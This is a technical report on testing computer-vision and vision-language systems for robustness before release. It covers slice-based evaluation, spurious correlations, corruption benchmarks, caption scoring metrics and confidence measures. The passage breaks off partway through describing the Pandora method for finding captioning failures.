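# Testing computer-vision systems for robustness before release, and reporting how they fail

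## What robustness testing is and why average accuracy is not enough

Computer-vision systems turn images into output that a person or another program can use, such as a label, a set of boxes, a list of matching faces, or a sentence. A system's robustness is how well it maintains its performance on inputs that differ from those its developers built and first tested it on. Robustness testing measures this, ideally before release. Testers collect or make images like those users may supply (blurred, dark, badly framed, full of unusual things), run the system on them, and identify the conditions under which its output is wrong. A difference between the images used in training or testing and those encountered in use is called a distribution shift. Much of the work is guessing which shifts will matter and then checking those guesses.

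This report refers repeatedly to four kinds of system. A classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "pacifier" or "water bottle". An object detector returns a set of boxes, each with a label and usually a confidence score. A face-search system compares a photograph of one face with a stored gallery and returns a ranked list of candidates, or an empty list if none scores high enough. An image captioning system returns a sentence or paragraph describing the image. Most new captioning products use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, so the same model can caption a picture or answer a question about it.

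### What an average hides

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a piece of text matches an image. To use it as a classifier without further training, the user supplies a photograph and a list of class names and takes the name with the highest score. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, examined one version of CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and found that its accuracy on baby pacifiers depended heavily on whether a baby was in the picture. According to Microsoft's *Frontiers of multimodal learning*, an article that summarises the work, CLIP classified 92.9% of pacifiers correctly when there was a baby and 30.8% when there was not. Its most common wrong label was "water bottle".

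Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pacifier photographs, 900 of them with a baby. CLIP gets 92.9% of the photographs with a baby right and 30.8% of those without, for an overall accuracy of 86.7%. That average does not show that the system fails on more than two-thirds of the photographs without a baby. If a shop used the same system on product photographs, only one in ten of which showed a baby, accuracy would be about 37% (0.1 × 92.9 + 0.9 × 30.8), solely because the mix of photographs had changed. An update can also raise the average while making the system worse on the group where it already fails most. If accuracy rose to 97% on the photographs with a baby and fell to 10% on the rest, the score on the original test set would rise to 88.3%.

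The gap is sixty-odd points, but its exact size is too uncertain to give to a decimal place. Yang and colleagues report 62.1 points in a table of associations they found by searching ImageNet's training images, and 69.2 points on the validation images, where they also report the 30.8%. Adding 62.1 to 30.8 gives Microsoft's 92.9, so the published pair may mix two sets of images. ImageNet also has only 50 validation photographs per class, so classifying one photograph differently changes the score of any subset of a class by at least two points.

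The photographs without a baby form a slice, a subset of test images that share a property. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting performance for each slice instead of as one average. The lowest accuracy on any slice is the worst-slice accuracy, which many papers call "worst-group" accuracy. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error, described together with the conditions under which it occurs, such as "labels a pacifier as a water bottle when no baby is in view." Users can watch for those conditions, which they could not identify from an overall figure such as "86.7% accurate."

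Researchers studied this problem by building a dataset called Waterbirds. They pasted cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water so that the background usually, but not always, matched the bird's habitat. Yang and colleagues ran CLIP on it with each of two image-processing networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14.

| Bird and background | Images in training set | CLIP with ResNet-50 | CLIP with ViT-L/14 |
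|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 91.6% | 55.6% |
| Average, weighted by training counts | | 90.8% | 88.5% |

The 90.8% is high because landbirds on land make up almost three quarters of the weight. The ResNet-50 version scores 72.2% when the four slices have equal weight. The worst slice also differs between the two columns, so a slice report on one version of a model is a poor guide to how the next version will fail.

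These tests depend on someone thinking to check for babies or backgrounds. Yang and colleagues partly automated that step. They used an object detector that accepts free-text names to tag what else appears in each photograph, then computed, for every class and tag, accuracy with the tag minus accuracy without it. Accuracy on can openers was 45.2 points higher when a can was in the photograph, and accuracy on erasers was 18.5 points higher when a hand was. A person still has to judge each result, because a model that does worse on taxis that are not yellow may be relying too much on a real feature of taxis. The search also misses anything the detector cannot name, such as lighting and contrast.

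### Four sources of failure

Some failures begin with images degraded by blur, noise, darkness, fog or a dirty lens. Testers simulate this damage with corruptions, which are controlled degradations applied at a stated severity.

Other failures come from unfamiliar content in a good-quality photograph. Training collections gathered from the internet are huge, but Microsoft points out that some everyday objects remain rare in them, which matters for tools that assist disabled people. A system that does well on holiday photos may also do badly on unfamiliar types of image, such as charts, scans or screenshots.

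The pacifier problem is an example of a spurious correlation, a misleading association that a model learns in training. Researchers understand fairly well where these correlations come from. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how often concepts appear together in CLIP's training data and how accurate CLIP is on images that combine them. The same pattern appears in larger models built on CLIP.

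Models newer than CLIP can also be misled by such cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 VLMs on multiple-choice questions about photographs that contain a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. OpenAI's o3 answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly but only 29.0% of the misleading ones, where random guessing would get 40.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers selected the misleading questions from those that another model, GPT-4o, got wrong, and any questions selected this way will look hard. On synthetic images with the same cues, o3 scored 50.0%, still 35.5 points below its score on ordinary questions.

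In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) ranked 18 openly available VLMs on yes/no questions about whether an object is present. They ranked the models once by errors on randomly chosen objects and once by hallucination, meaning here a "yes" to an object that the scene suggests but does not contain, such as a remote control near a television. The rank correlation was −0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A buyer who picked the model with the fewest errors on random objects would learn almost nothing about how it ranked on hallucination. The result covers short yes/no answers and open models, many of them run in compressed form, so it may not carry over to captions from the largest commercial systems.

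Deliberate attacks differ from failures that arise in ordinary use because someone sets out to cause a wrong answer, for example by altering a few pixels or sticking a handwritten label reading "apple" on a toaster. The rarity of such images in ordinary use is a poor measure of the danger, because attackers seek them out. The cases in the following sections deal mainly with degraded images, unfamiliar content and misleading associations.

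### Deciding whether an output is correct

Every test needs a test oracle, which is the label, human judge or rule used to decide whether an output is correct. In *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems*, Wotawa, Klampfl and Jahaj (2021) define a test case as an image and its expected output. The system passes if its actual output matches the expected one. Their scheme also covers images too damaged to use. If a light fails and the camera delivers a black frame, the expected output is an error message, and any confident label counts as a failure.

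For a classifier, the oracle is the correct label. For a detector, it is a labelled box and a minimum overlap between that box and the predicted one. Testers measure overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and commonly accept 0.5 or more. For face search, the oracle is a record of who is in each photograph. Captions are harder to judge because many different captions of one image can be right.

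The traditional way round this is to compare the caption with captions that people wrote for the same image. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts how many of the caption's words and short word sequences also occur in the human references. In the notation of Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on VLMs,

BLEU = BP × exp( (1/N) × Σ log pₙ ),

where pₙ is the share of the caption's n-word sequences that match a reference and BP is a penalty for captions that are too short. CIDEr, designed for captioning, gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the whole collection and then measures how closely the weighted counts of caption and references agree. Neither formula has a term for the image.

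Suppose a photograph shows a terrier asleep, and the reference caption is "A dog sleeping on a couch". The incorrect caption "A cat sleeping on a couch" matches five of the reference's six words, while a correct caption, "Brown terrier curled up on the sofa", shares only one of its seven words with the reference.

*Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports a test that pairs each true caption with a copy in which one word is wrong. BLEU gave the true caption the higher score 66.2% of the time, and CIDEr did so 85.7% of the time. CIDEr scores also depend on caption length. The VLM LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.6 when it wrote captions of about 15 words for COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, and 0.3 when it wrote about 50 words. Human captions scored 87.6 against the other human captions of the same images, while BLIP-2,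 a model tuned on COCO captions, scored 146.0. That higher score is weak evidence that BLIP-2 describes photographs better than people do, because CIDEr largely measures how closely a caption follows the style of COCO captions.

Newer scores do use the image, and Sarto and colleagues find that they work much better on long captions. But several use CLIP, and Vo warns that such a score can rate a caption higher for mentioning plausible objects that are absent. A test oracle based on such a score may therefore have the same failure the tester is looking for. CHAIR, a more direct check on hallucination, divides the number of objects a caption wrongly names by the total number it names, but it covers only a fixed list of COCO objects and their synonyms.

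*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead tests captions with 25,650 multiple-choice questions about 346 images. A language model reads only the caption and answers each question from it, or picks "not mentioned". This measures separately how often the caption supports any answer and how often that answer is right, which BLEU and CIDEr combine into one score. The results suggest that current captioners differ much more in what they leave out than in what they get wrong. Across 13 VLMs, when the caption supported an answer, that answer was right between 92.7% and 94.5% of the time. Coverage ranged from 36.4% of questions for GPT-4o to 73.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 50.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 58.3%.

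The scores depend on the language model that reads the captions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, helped write the questions. More important for robustness, annotators kept only images that were sharp, well exposed and sensibly framed, so the scores show only how captioners perform on good photographs. When there is no answer key, testers can still use metamorphic tests, which change an input in a known way and check that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should.

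### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system passes every test. How bad could it still be? If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. That bound is about 1% after 300 tests without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

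The rule applies to each slice separately, so disaggregated evaluation needs many more test images. If 300 tests without a failure are spread evenly over six slices, each slice has only 50, and the bound on its failure rate is about 6%. The tests must also be independent, so ten frames from one video, or ten blurred copies of one photograph, do not count as ten tests. Most importantly, the bound holds only for images sampled like those the system will process in use. For example, 300 correct answers on pacifiers with babies do not bound the failure rate for pacifiers on a shop shelf.

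### The steps of a test before release

Mohammad and Younis mention building inspection, where a model checks whether safety equipment is present. A developer planning to release such a model, for example one that determines whether a photograph shows a fire extinguisher, would go through eight steps.

1. State the intended use and conditions. Inspectors take the photographs with their phones, often in poor light. A false "no" costs them a second look, whereas a false "yes" leaves a corridor without an extinguisher.
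2. Choose the images. Real inspections are the best source. The developer then adds more from slices that are rare but important: dim stairwells, and walls that have the bracket and the sign but no extinguisher.
3. Choose an oracle. Here it could be the inspector's written record from the spot, with a second person to settle disputes.
4. Set a pass mark for each slice as well as overall, for instance no false "yes" in 300 photographs of empty brackets. This has to happen before anyone sees results. Mohammad and Younis fixed their own predictions in advance, and one of them, for COCO images, failed; had they chosen the criterion afterwards, they could have missed that or explained it away.
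5. Run the test on the exact version intended for release, with the wording of the question that users will get. A slight rephrasing can change how a VLM behaves.
6. Analyse the failures. Sort them by slice, look for conditions they share, and describe the failure modes. Some will be errors in the answer key: Mohammad and Younis had a separate model check items on which nearly all their candidates disagreed with the label, and dropped 835 of them.
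7. Report the result for each slice with the number of images behind it, the failure modes in words an inspector can act on, and the conditions that nobody tested.
8. Decide whether to release the system, release it with restrictions, repair it or stop. A repaired system needs fresh images, because photographs that guided the repair can no longer serve as an independent test.

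## Corrupted images: from ImageNet-C to vision-language models

Image corruption is the easiest of the four sources of failure to test, because a program can corrupt existing test photographs and their original labels usually still apply. Only the images change, so any new errors come from the corruption.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made testing on corrupted images a standard procedure for classifiers. Their test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type is applied at five severities, giving 75 corrupted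 versions of every photograph.

The corruptions are for test images only. If a developer also trains a model on the snow filter, the model's score on snowy test images shows how well it has adapted to that filter, which is a poor guide to how it will handle corruptions it wasn't trained on. A fixed list also stops developers from reporting only the corruptions their own model handles well.

### Scoring a damaged test set

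Raw error rates are hard to average across corruptions, because some types are much harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a fixed baseline, AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Write E(s) for a model's error rate on one type of corruption at severity s, and B(s) for the baseline's. The corruption error for that type is

CE = Σ E(s) / Σ B(s), summed over the five severities.

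The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 types. A second measure, relative corruption error, first subtracts the errors that each model makes on clean images:

Relative CE = Σ (E(s) − E(clean)) / Σ (B(s) − B(clean)).

Here is an invented example for one type of blur.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 24% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 250 |
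| Baseline's error | 44% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 395 |

CE is 250 / 395, or 63%, so the model makes 63 errors on blurred photographs for every 100 the baseline makes. Relative CE is (250 − 120) / (395 − 220) = 130 / 175, or 74%, so blur lowers the model's accuracy by about three quarters as much as the baseline's, an average of 26 percentage points against 35.

Relative CE can rise while CE stays the same. Suppose the developer cuts the model's clean error from 24% to 10% and its errors on blurred photographs don't change. CE remains 63%, but relative CE rises to 200 / 175, or 114%, although no user is worse off. Relative CE shows how well a model maintains its performance when images are damaged. The plain error rate on damaged images is usually more useful for choosing between two models.

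Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative corruption robustness barely changed between AlexNet and the later, much more accurate ResNet classifiers. This suggests that newer classifiers did better on damaged photographs mainly because they did better on all photographs.

An mCE also gives each type of corruption the same weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisMoDAI*, give the definition behind such scores as

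E over c [ P( F(c(x)) = y ) ],

the probability that system F is right about image x after corruption c, averaged over corruptions in proportion to how often each occurs in the real world. Nobody knows those proportions for a new product, so benchmarks use equal weights. Elastic distortion, which warps a picture as if it were printed on rubber, then counts as much as motion blur, which is probably far more common in phone photographs.

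### Which corruptions do the most damage

A VLM might cope better than a classifier because it can use the question and its general knowledge to fill in what the damage hides. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested this on 11 openly available models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. It used 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity, plus seven on/off changes such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests specialist knowledge and reasoning with ten options per question. The main results cover the nine models that answer directly, not the two that write out their reasoning first.

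The table gives the average loss of accuracy on MMBench, in percentage points, for the two families with three models each.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | middle | high | InternVL3.5: low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlargement (upsampling) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
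| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Sixfold enlargement lowered every model's MMBench score the most, by 26 to 34 points. Heavy JPEG compression, which leaves visible blocks in a picture, lowered these two families' scores by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues summarise the pattern as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suggest that it arises because most VLMs cut an image into small patches before processing it, and that warping and resampling disturb the arrangement of each patch while compression and darkness leave it intact. They did not test this hypothesis.

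Enlarging a picture leaves its content in place, so the loss of 30 points is surprising and needs checking before anyone acts on it. If the test code crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, a sixfold enlargement keeps only one thirty-sixth of the scene, and no system could answer most questions about the rest. A developer should find out whether the code does this, and then check the resizing step in the product's own software too.

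Some of the on/off changes can also make the answer key wrong. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. However, inverting the colours changes the correct answer to a question about a car's colour, and mirroring changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left. The answer key stays the same, so a model that describes the altered picture correctly loses marks. These losses mix real failures with errors in the answer key, and a tester would have to remove the affected questions to separate them.

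Larger models were not reliably more robust. Saxena and colleagues call a failure severe when a setting reduces a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its accuracy on clean images. The Qwen models with 4 and 30 billion parameters both had severe failures in 3.8% of settings on MMBench. The InternVL3.5 model with 4 billion parameters had them in 9.8% of settings, and the one with 14 billion had them in 9.0%.

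Writing out the reasoning did not protect the models either. On MMMU-Pro, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35.2% on clean images when it answered directly, and its worst loss was 9.0 points. The version that reasons first scored 50.0% on clean images, so it had more accuracy to lose, and its worst loss was 23.1 points. Its average loss was only 3.8 points, so it was still the better model on most corrupted images.

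That comparison depends on how much a model uses the image. Saxena and colleagues measured this by asking the same questions without the image. Their measure, visual gain, is accuracy with a clean image minus accuracy with no image. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and the corruptions slightly raised its average score. A tester who saw only that score might conclude that the model was robust, although it was answering mostly from the text.

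To correct for this, they divide each loss by the visual gain, so that 100% means the damaged image is no more useful than no image. They call the result relative corruption error, but it differs from the ImageNet-C measure of the same name. Averaged over all settings, Gemma 3 lost 6.4% of its visual gain on MMBench and 24.2% on MMMU-Pro.

Their mCE figures show why some correction is necessary. With Gemma 3 as the baseline, the largest Qwen model has an mCE of 62.9% on MMBench, the best of the nine models. Its clean error is 9.3%, which is 63.3% of Gemma's 14.7%. Every model's mCE is within about seven points of its clean-error ratio, and most are within two. In this benchmark, ranking models by mCE comes close to ranking them by accuracy on undamaged images.

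### Whether stated severity predicts damage

Testers often run a corruption at its highest severity and assume that a system which passes will also pass at lower ones. Saxena and colleagues found an exception in glass blur, which imitates frosted glass. Averaged over nine models, it cost 8.1 points on MMBench at low severity and less at higher ones. Darkening the image at high severity, to a tenth of its brightness, cost only 1.6. (Their breakdown by family gives 4.0 for the Qwen models under the brightness corruption, which is hard to reconcile with that average, but both figures are well below 8.1.)

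The oddity may come from how the images are made. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and smooths the result. The severity setting in this benchmark controls the smoothing, so a higher setting may hide some of the disorder that the swapping creates. If so, the images labelled "high" are mislabelled, because they are less damaged in the way that affects the model.

In Saxena and colleagues' results, the severity label is a very poor guide to difficulty across types of corruption, as glass blur and darkness show, but a fairly good one within a single type on MMBench. The average share of visual gain lost there rises from 1.6% at low severity to 4.0% at middle severity and 9.7% at high severity. Losses of more than ten points occurred in 2 of 378 combinations of model and corruption at low severity, 9 at middle and 38 at high. Their general conclusion that visual severity is a weak predictor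 of difficulty is therefore broader than their figures support.

They also counted how often a loss failed to grow with severity, meaning that it was larger at low than at middle severity, or larger at middle than at high. This happened in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect, the expected rate would be about 83%, because five of the six possible orders of three losses count as failures. The count includes reversals of any size, so a single answer, worth 0.12 points on a set of 869 questions, can decide whether a case counts. The rate on MMMU-Pro is high partly because the models gain so little from its images that there is little trend to find.

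A developer has to test every type and severity of corruption that users may meet. The claim that a system "withstands medium severity" has no fixed meaning unless the severity levels are tied to something outside the benchmark, such as limits derived from human vision.

### When the answer survives but the confidence does not

Accuracy measures only whether a model chooses the right option. A model may choose correctly on both a clean image and a blurred one, but give the right option 90% probability on the first and only 50% on the second. Its accuracy is the same on both. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bench-C, a test built to detect such changes.

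Sui and colleagues built Bench-C from 4,000 multiple-choice questions in six existing benchmarks. They ran three small vision-language models on damaged versions of the images, then kept 849 questions that covered diverse subjects and on which the models' answers varied with severity. They deliberately discarded questions that damage did not affect, so error rates on Bench-C are higher than a user would see, as they acknowledge. Applying 19 corruptions at five severities gives 80,655 pairs of damaged image and question, but fewer independent tests, because each question appears 95 times.

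Their Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) compares a model's probabilities over the answer options before and after the damage. It has two ingredients.

- The misalignment C is the distance between the model's highest probability and the truth. For a correct answer given with probability 0.9, C is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. For a wrong answer given with probability 0.9, C is 0.9.
- The uncertainty S is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, divided by its maximum, log K, for K options. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options are equal.

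With ΔC and ΔS for the changes that the damage causes, and [x]₊ for x when it is positive and 0 otherwise,

RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊.

The first term rewards a better fit between a model's confidence and the truth. The second adds a penalty when the fit worsens and the model becomes more certain. The third reduces the reward when the fit improves but the model becomes less certain. The score ranges from −2 to 1.

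In two invented cases with four answer options each, corruption leaves accuracy unchanged but gives a negative RAS. In the first, blur lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.5 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other three options. C rises from 0.1 to 0.5, uncertainty (S) also rises, and RAS is −0.4. In the second, the model is wrong before and after corruption, but the probability of its wrong answer rises from 0.4 to 0.9. C rises by 0.5, S falls by about 0.65, and RAS is −0.5 − 0.5 × 0.65, or about −0.82.

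Sui and colleagues ran 13 open models and sorted the results by whether each answer was right before and after the damage.

| Clean image | Damaged image | Share of pairs | Average RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% | −0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% | −0.709 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% | +0.462 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% | −0.021 |

They report that mild corruption can raise accuracy while making the probabilities behind the answers less reliable. The gain appears only under particular conditions, and all 13 models lost accuracy on average, by between 4.0 and 11.5 points. Accuracy can rise because corruption turns some wrong answers into right ones, as the table shows. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, and slight blur makes 30 of those answers wrong but corrects 40 others. Accuracy rises by one point, yet 70 answers have changed for no reason a user could see. A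 tester should report how many answers became wrong and how many became right, alongside the net change.

Other evidence that mild damage helps is also weak. In *VLM-RobustBench*, light Gaussian noise and small changes in brightness raised average accuracy on MMBench by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is one or two questions per model. Saxena and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from these gains.

RAS is less clearly better than accuracy for comparing models. Multiplying each share in the table by its average score shows that answers that changed from right to wrong contribute −0.085 to the overall RAS of −0.080, while answers that stayed right contribute −0.008. Most of the score therefore comes from failures that accuracy already counts. Ranking the 13 models by loss of accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by RAS, and no model moves more than two places. RAS is more useful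 for single cases, such as a wrong answer that becomes more confident. A product that asks users to retake a photograph when confidence is low would miss such errors.

Most commercial services do not reveal their models' probabilities, so Sui and colleagues estimated them by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. On a subset of 100 questions, corrupting the images lowered accuracy by 7.6 points for ChatGPT-4 Omni and 8.4 points for Qwen3-VL-Plus. Both drops were within the range of the open models, and 100 questions are too few to rank the two. None of the VLM studies in this section tested a commercial model released in 2026, so they do not show how well the newest captioning products handle damaged images.

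### Captions of damaged images

A caption can go wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, and the methods for judging whether it is correct are weaker. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, tested eight open models, including BLIP-2 and two versions of LLaVA, on 1,000 photographs from the Flickr30k collection. They scored the captions with BLEU, CIDEr and similar metrics based on the words a caption shares with a human-written reference. They also used a language model to turn each caption and its reference into vectors, and measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. This similarity score gives credit for paraphrases, but like BLEU, it compares the caption only with the reference, not with the image.

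BLIP-2 scored 0.649 for similarity on clean photographs, 0.471 under heavy Gaussian noise and 0.437 under heavy snow. Its CIDEr score fell proportionally much further, from 47.9 to 13.7 under noise and 10.2 under snow. Neither score distinguishes a vague caption, which is a nuisance, from a confident false one, which could mislead a user.

Few of the study's other comparisons are well supported. Its results table lists a different model at each noise level, so it cannot show how any single model responds as noise increases. For Gaussian noise, the similarity scores are 0.431 for one model at low severity, 0.498 for another at middle severity, and 0.471 for BLIP-2 at high severity. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli name JPEG compression as the hardest condition, with a score of 0.228, but their table has no row for JPEG. In *VLM-RobustBench*, JPEG compression was among the least harmful corruptions,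 although the tasks and settings differed.

Severity labels also differ between the studies. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli call Gaussian noise mild at a standard deviation of 0.1 and severe at 1.0, while Saxena and colleagues use 0.1 as their high setting. If both studies are on the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, the mildest noise in the first is as strong as the strongest noise in the second.

*VisMoDAI* is an interactive tool for studying the same problem in more detail. An analyst can use it to trace a fall in caption scores to particular kinds of error and particular groups of images. Wang and colleagues demonstrated it on BLIP-2 with photographs from COCO, using 16 corruptions at five severities.

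1. Charts of six caption scores show at which severity each corruption begins to do harm.
2. The tool breaks each caption into objects, attributes and relations, such as "car", "grey car" and "car on street", and compares them with the human captions. When an element has no match there, CLIP checks it against the image, and the tool accepts it if the similarity is above 0.25. The error rate is the share of elements that remain unsupported.
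3. The tool groups images that look alike and produce similar errors, so that the analyst can inspect a whole group.

An expert who used the tool on snow found that scores were lowest at severity 4 and recovered slightly at 5. At severity 4, the error rate for relations was 72.4%, against 57.9% on clean images. The clean-image rate is so high that the measure probably counts as errors many correct relations that the short human captions omit. The rise of 14.6 points is therefore more informative than either rate. The check also relies on CLIP, so CLIP's own weaknesses can affect it.

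The largest group of affected images, many of them indoor scenes, had the label "snow fall from ceiling". In one, BLIP-2 called a bathtub a sink after the filter covered the room with snow. A second expert, who was also a co-author, examined contrast and found a brown cat described as white. Two users, one of whom helped build the tool, are too few to show that other analysts would find the same failures.

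Wang and colleagues then tested whether the tool helps repair a model. They trained BLIP-2 further on 132 snow-covered images from that group and compared the result with versions trained on other selections of images. They scored every version on 1,000 test images with snow at severity 4.

| Extra training images, with snow | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 104.2 |
| 132 chosen at random | 107.8 |
| 132 with the highest error rates | 107.5 |
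| 132 chosen with the tool | 108.1 |
| 4,000 | 108.0 |

Choosing images with the tool raised the score by 3.9 points, and choosing them at random raised it by 3.6. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from training on snow, however the images were chosen, and the 0.3-point difference could easily disappear if the training were repeated. The repair also breaks the ImageNet-C rule, because the model trained on the same corruption that the test applied. The result shows that a small amount of training can reduce a known weakness, but not that BLIP-2 became more robust to damage in general, or even to photographs of real snow.

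### Whether synthetic damage predicts failures on real photographs

The main objection to these tests is that filters may produce images unlike anything a user will submit. A snowstorm in a bathroom is an extreme example. Real images can also be damaged in several ways at once. A photo taken in a dim kitchen may be dark, noisy, blurred by movement and badly framed, as photos taken by blind people often are. The corruption benchmarks above mostly apply one kind of damage at a time to a well-composed picture. Sui and colleagues say Bench-C does not cover mixed damage, camera artefacts or repeated compression.

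Corruptions also leave the content of a picture unchanged. If a model recognises pacifiers only when a baby is present, blurring its test photographs at five severities will not reveal the problem, because the baby is still in them. Other test sets address changes in content. Saxena and colleagues cite ImageNet-R, which contains unusual renderings of familiar objects, and ObjectNet, which changes viewpoints and backgrounds. A good score on corrupted images is not evidence that a model will do well on either of these.

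*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the opposite criticism, that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it treats the corruption in each image as new, even when the system has already encountered it many times. A roadside camera may record fog for hours, and a system that adjusts to its recent images could recover some accuracy. The argument applies less to a captioning app, whose next photograph may come from a different user in a different room.

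The reply to the main objection is that synthetic damage lets testers see what caused a failure. Naturally bad photographs differ from good ones in subject, framing and light as well as blur, so a lower score on them does not identify the cause. With synthetic damage, the tester asks the same question about the same photograph before and after damaging it. This is also faster than gathering real failures. Wang and colleagues produced 80 damaged versions of 5,000 photographs in about 12 hours, while collecting and labelling that many real failures could take months.

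This reply justifies using corruptions to find possible weaknesses, but not to predict how often a product will fail or which of two models will fail less. Even among synthetic corruptions, the ranking of models depends on which corruptions are tested. Under heavy pixelation, InternVL3.5 lost 13.0 points on MMBench and Molmo2 lost 8.3, but under sixfold enlargement, InternVL3.5 lost 30.6 and Molmo2 lost 33.5.

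A researcher could test whether models rank in the same order on synthetic damage as on real photographs by running them on a corrupted set and on naturally poor photographs, then computing the rank correlation, as Mohammad and Younis did for their two kinds of error. None of the VLM studies described here made that comparison, so the dispute remains open for these models. A developer can run a smaller version of the comparison before release. If motion blur causes the largest loss in the synthetic test, the developer can collect a few hundred photographs that intended users blurred by accident, ask the same users to retake each one with a steady hand, and check whether the loss appears there too.

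## Finding the conditions of failure in an image captioning system: Pandora

In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), all at Microsoft Research, introduced Pandora, a set of methods for finding conditions of failure that nobody has suspected yet. A corruption test, by contrast, starts with a condition the tester already suspects, such as blur. Pandora uses ordinary photographs and people's judgements of their captions to find what the photographs with bad captions have in common. The researchers tried it on a captioner that was one of the winners of a 2015 competition and the blueprint for several applications, including tools that describe images to blind people.

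### One photograph's path through the captioner

The captioner has three components, which run one after another. Its developers trained each one separately on COCO.

1. The visual detector takes the image and returns a list of words, each with a score. It can choose only from the 1,000 commonest words in the training captions.
2. The language model takes the words, without the image, and generates 500 likely sentences. Each sentence has a log-likelihood, which measures how probable it is as a piece of language.
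3. The caption reranker compares the sentences with the image. It combines the result with each sentence's log-likelihood and length, and the top-ranked sentence becomes the caption.

For a photograph of a snowboarder, the detector's list included "snowboard" (0.96), "snow" (0.94), "man" (0.89), "mountain" (0.87) and "skis" (0.71). The language model gave "A man riding skis on a snowy mountain" a log-likelihood of −5.62 and "A man flying through the air on a snowboard" −9.51. If these are natural logarithms, the sentence about skis was about 49 times as probable. The reranker, which does use the image, still put the snowboard sentence first.

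A later component can remove an earlier error, as here, or make it worse. A wrong final caption seldom shows by itself which component caused the error.

### From judgements to conditions of failure

Pandora has five steps.

1. Crowd workers look at a photograph and its caption and say whether the caption would be satisfactory as a description for a visually impaired person. Their majority vote is the test oracle.
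2. Workers correct the detector's word list by removing wrong words and adding missing ones, so that it contains only what a caption should mention.
3. A program clusters the photographs by the objects in their lists. It repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and the developer decides how far to go. Skiing and snowboarding can stay apart or form one cluster.
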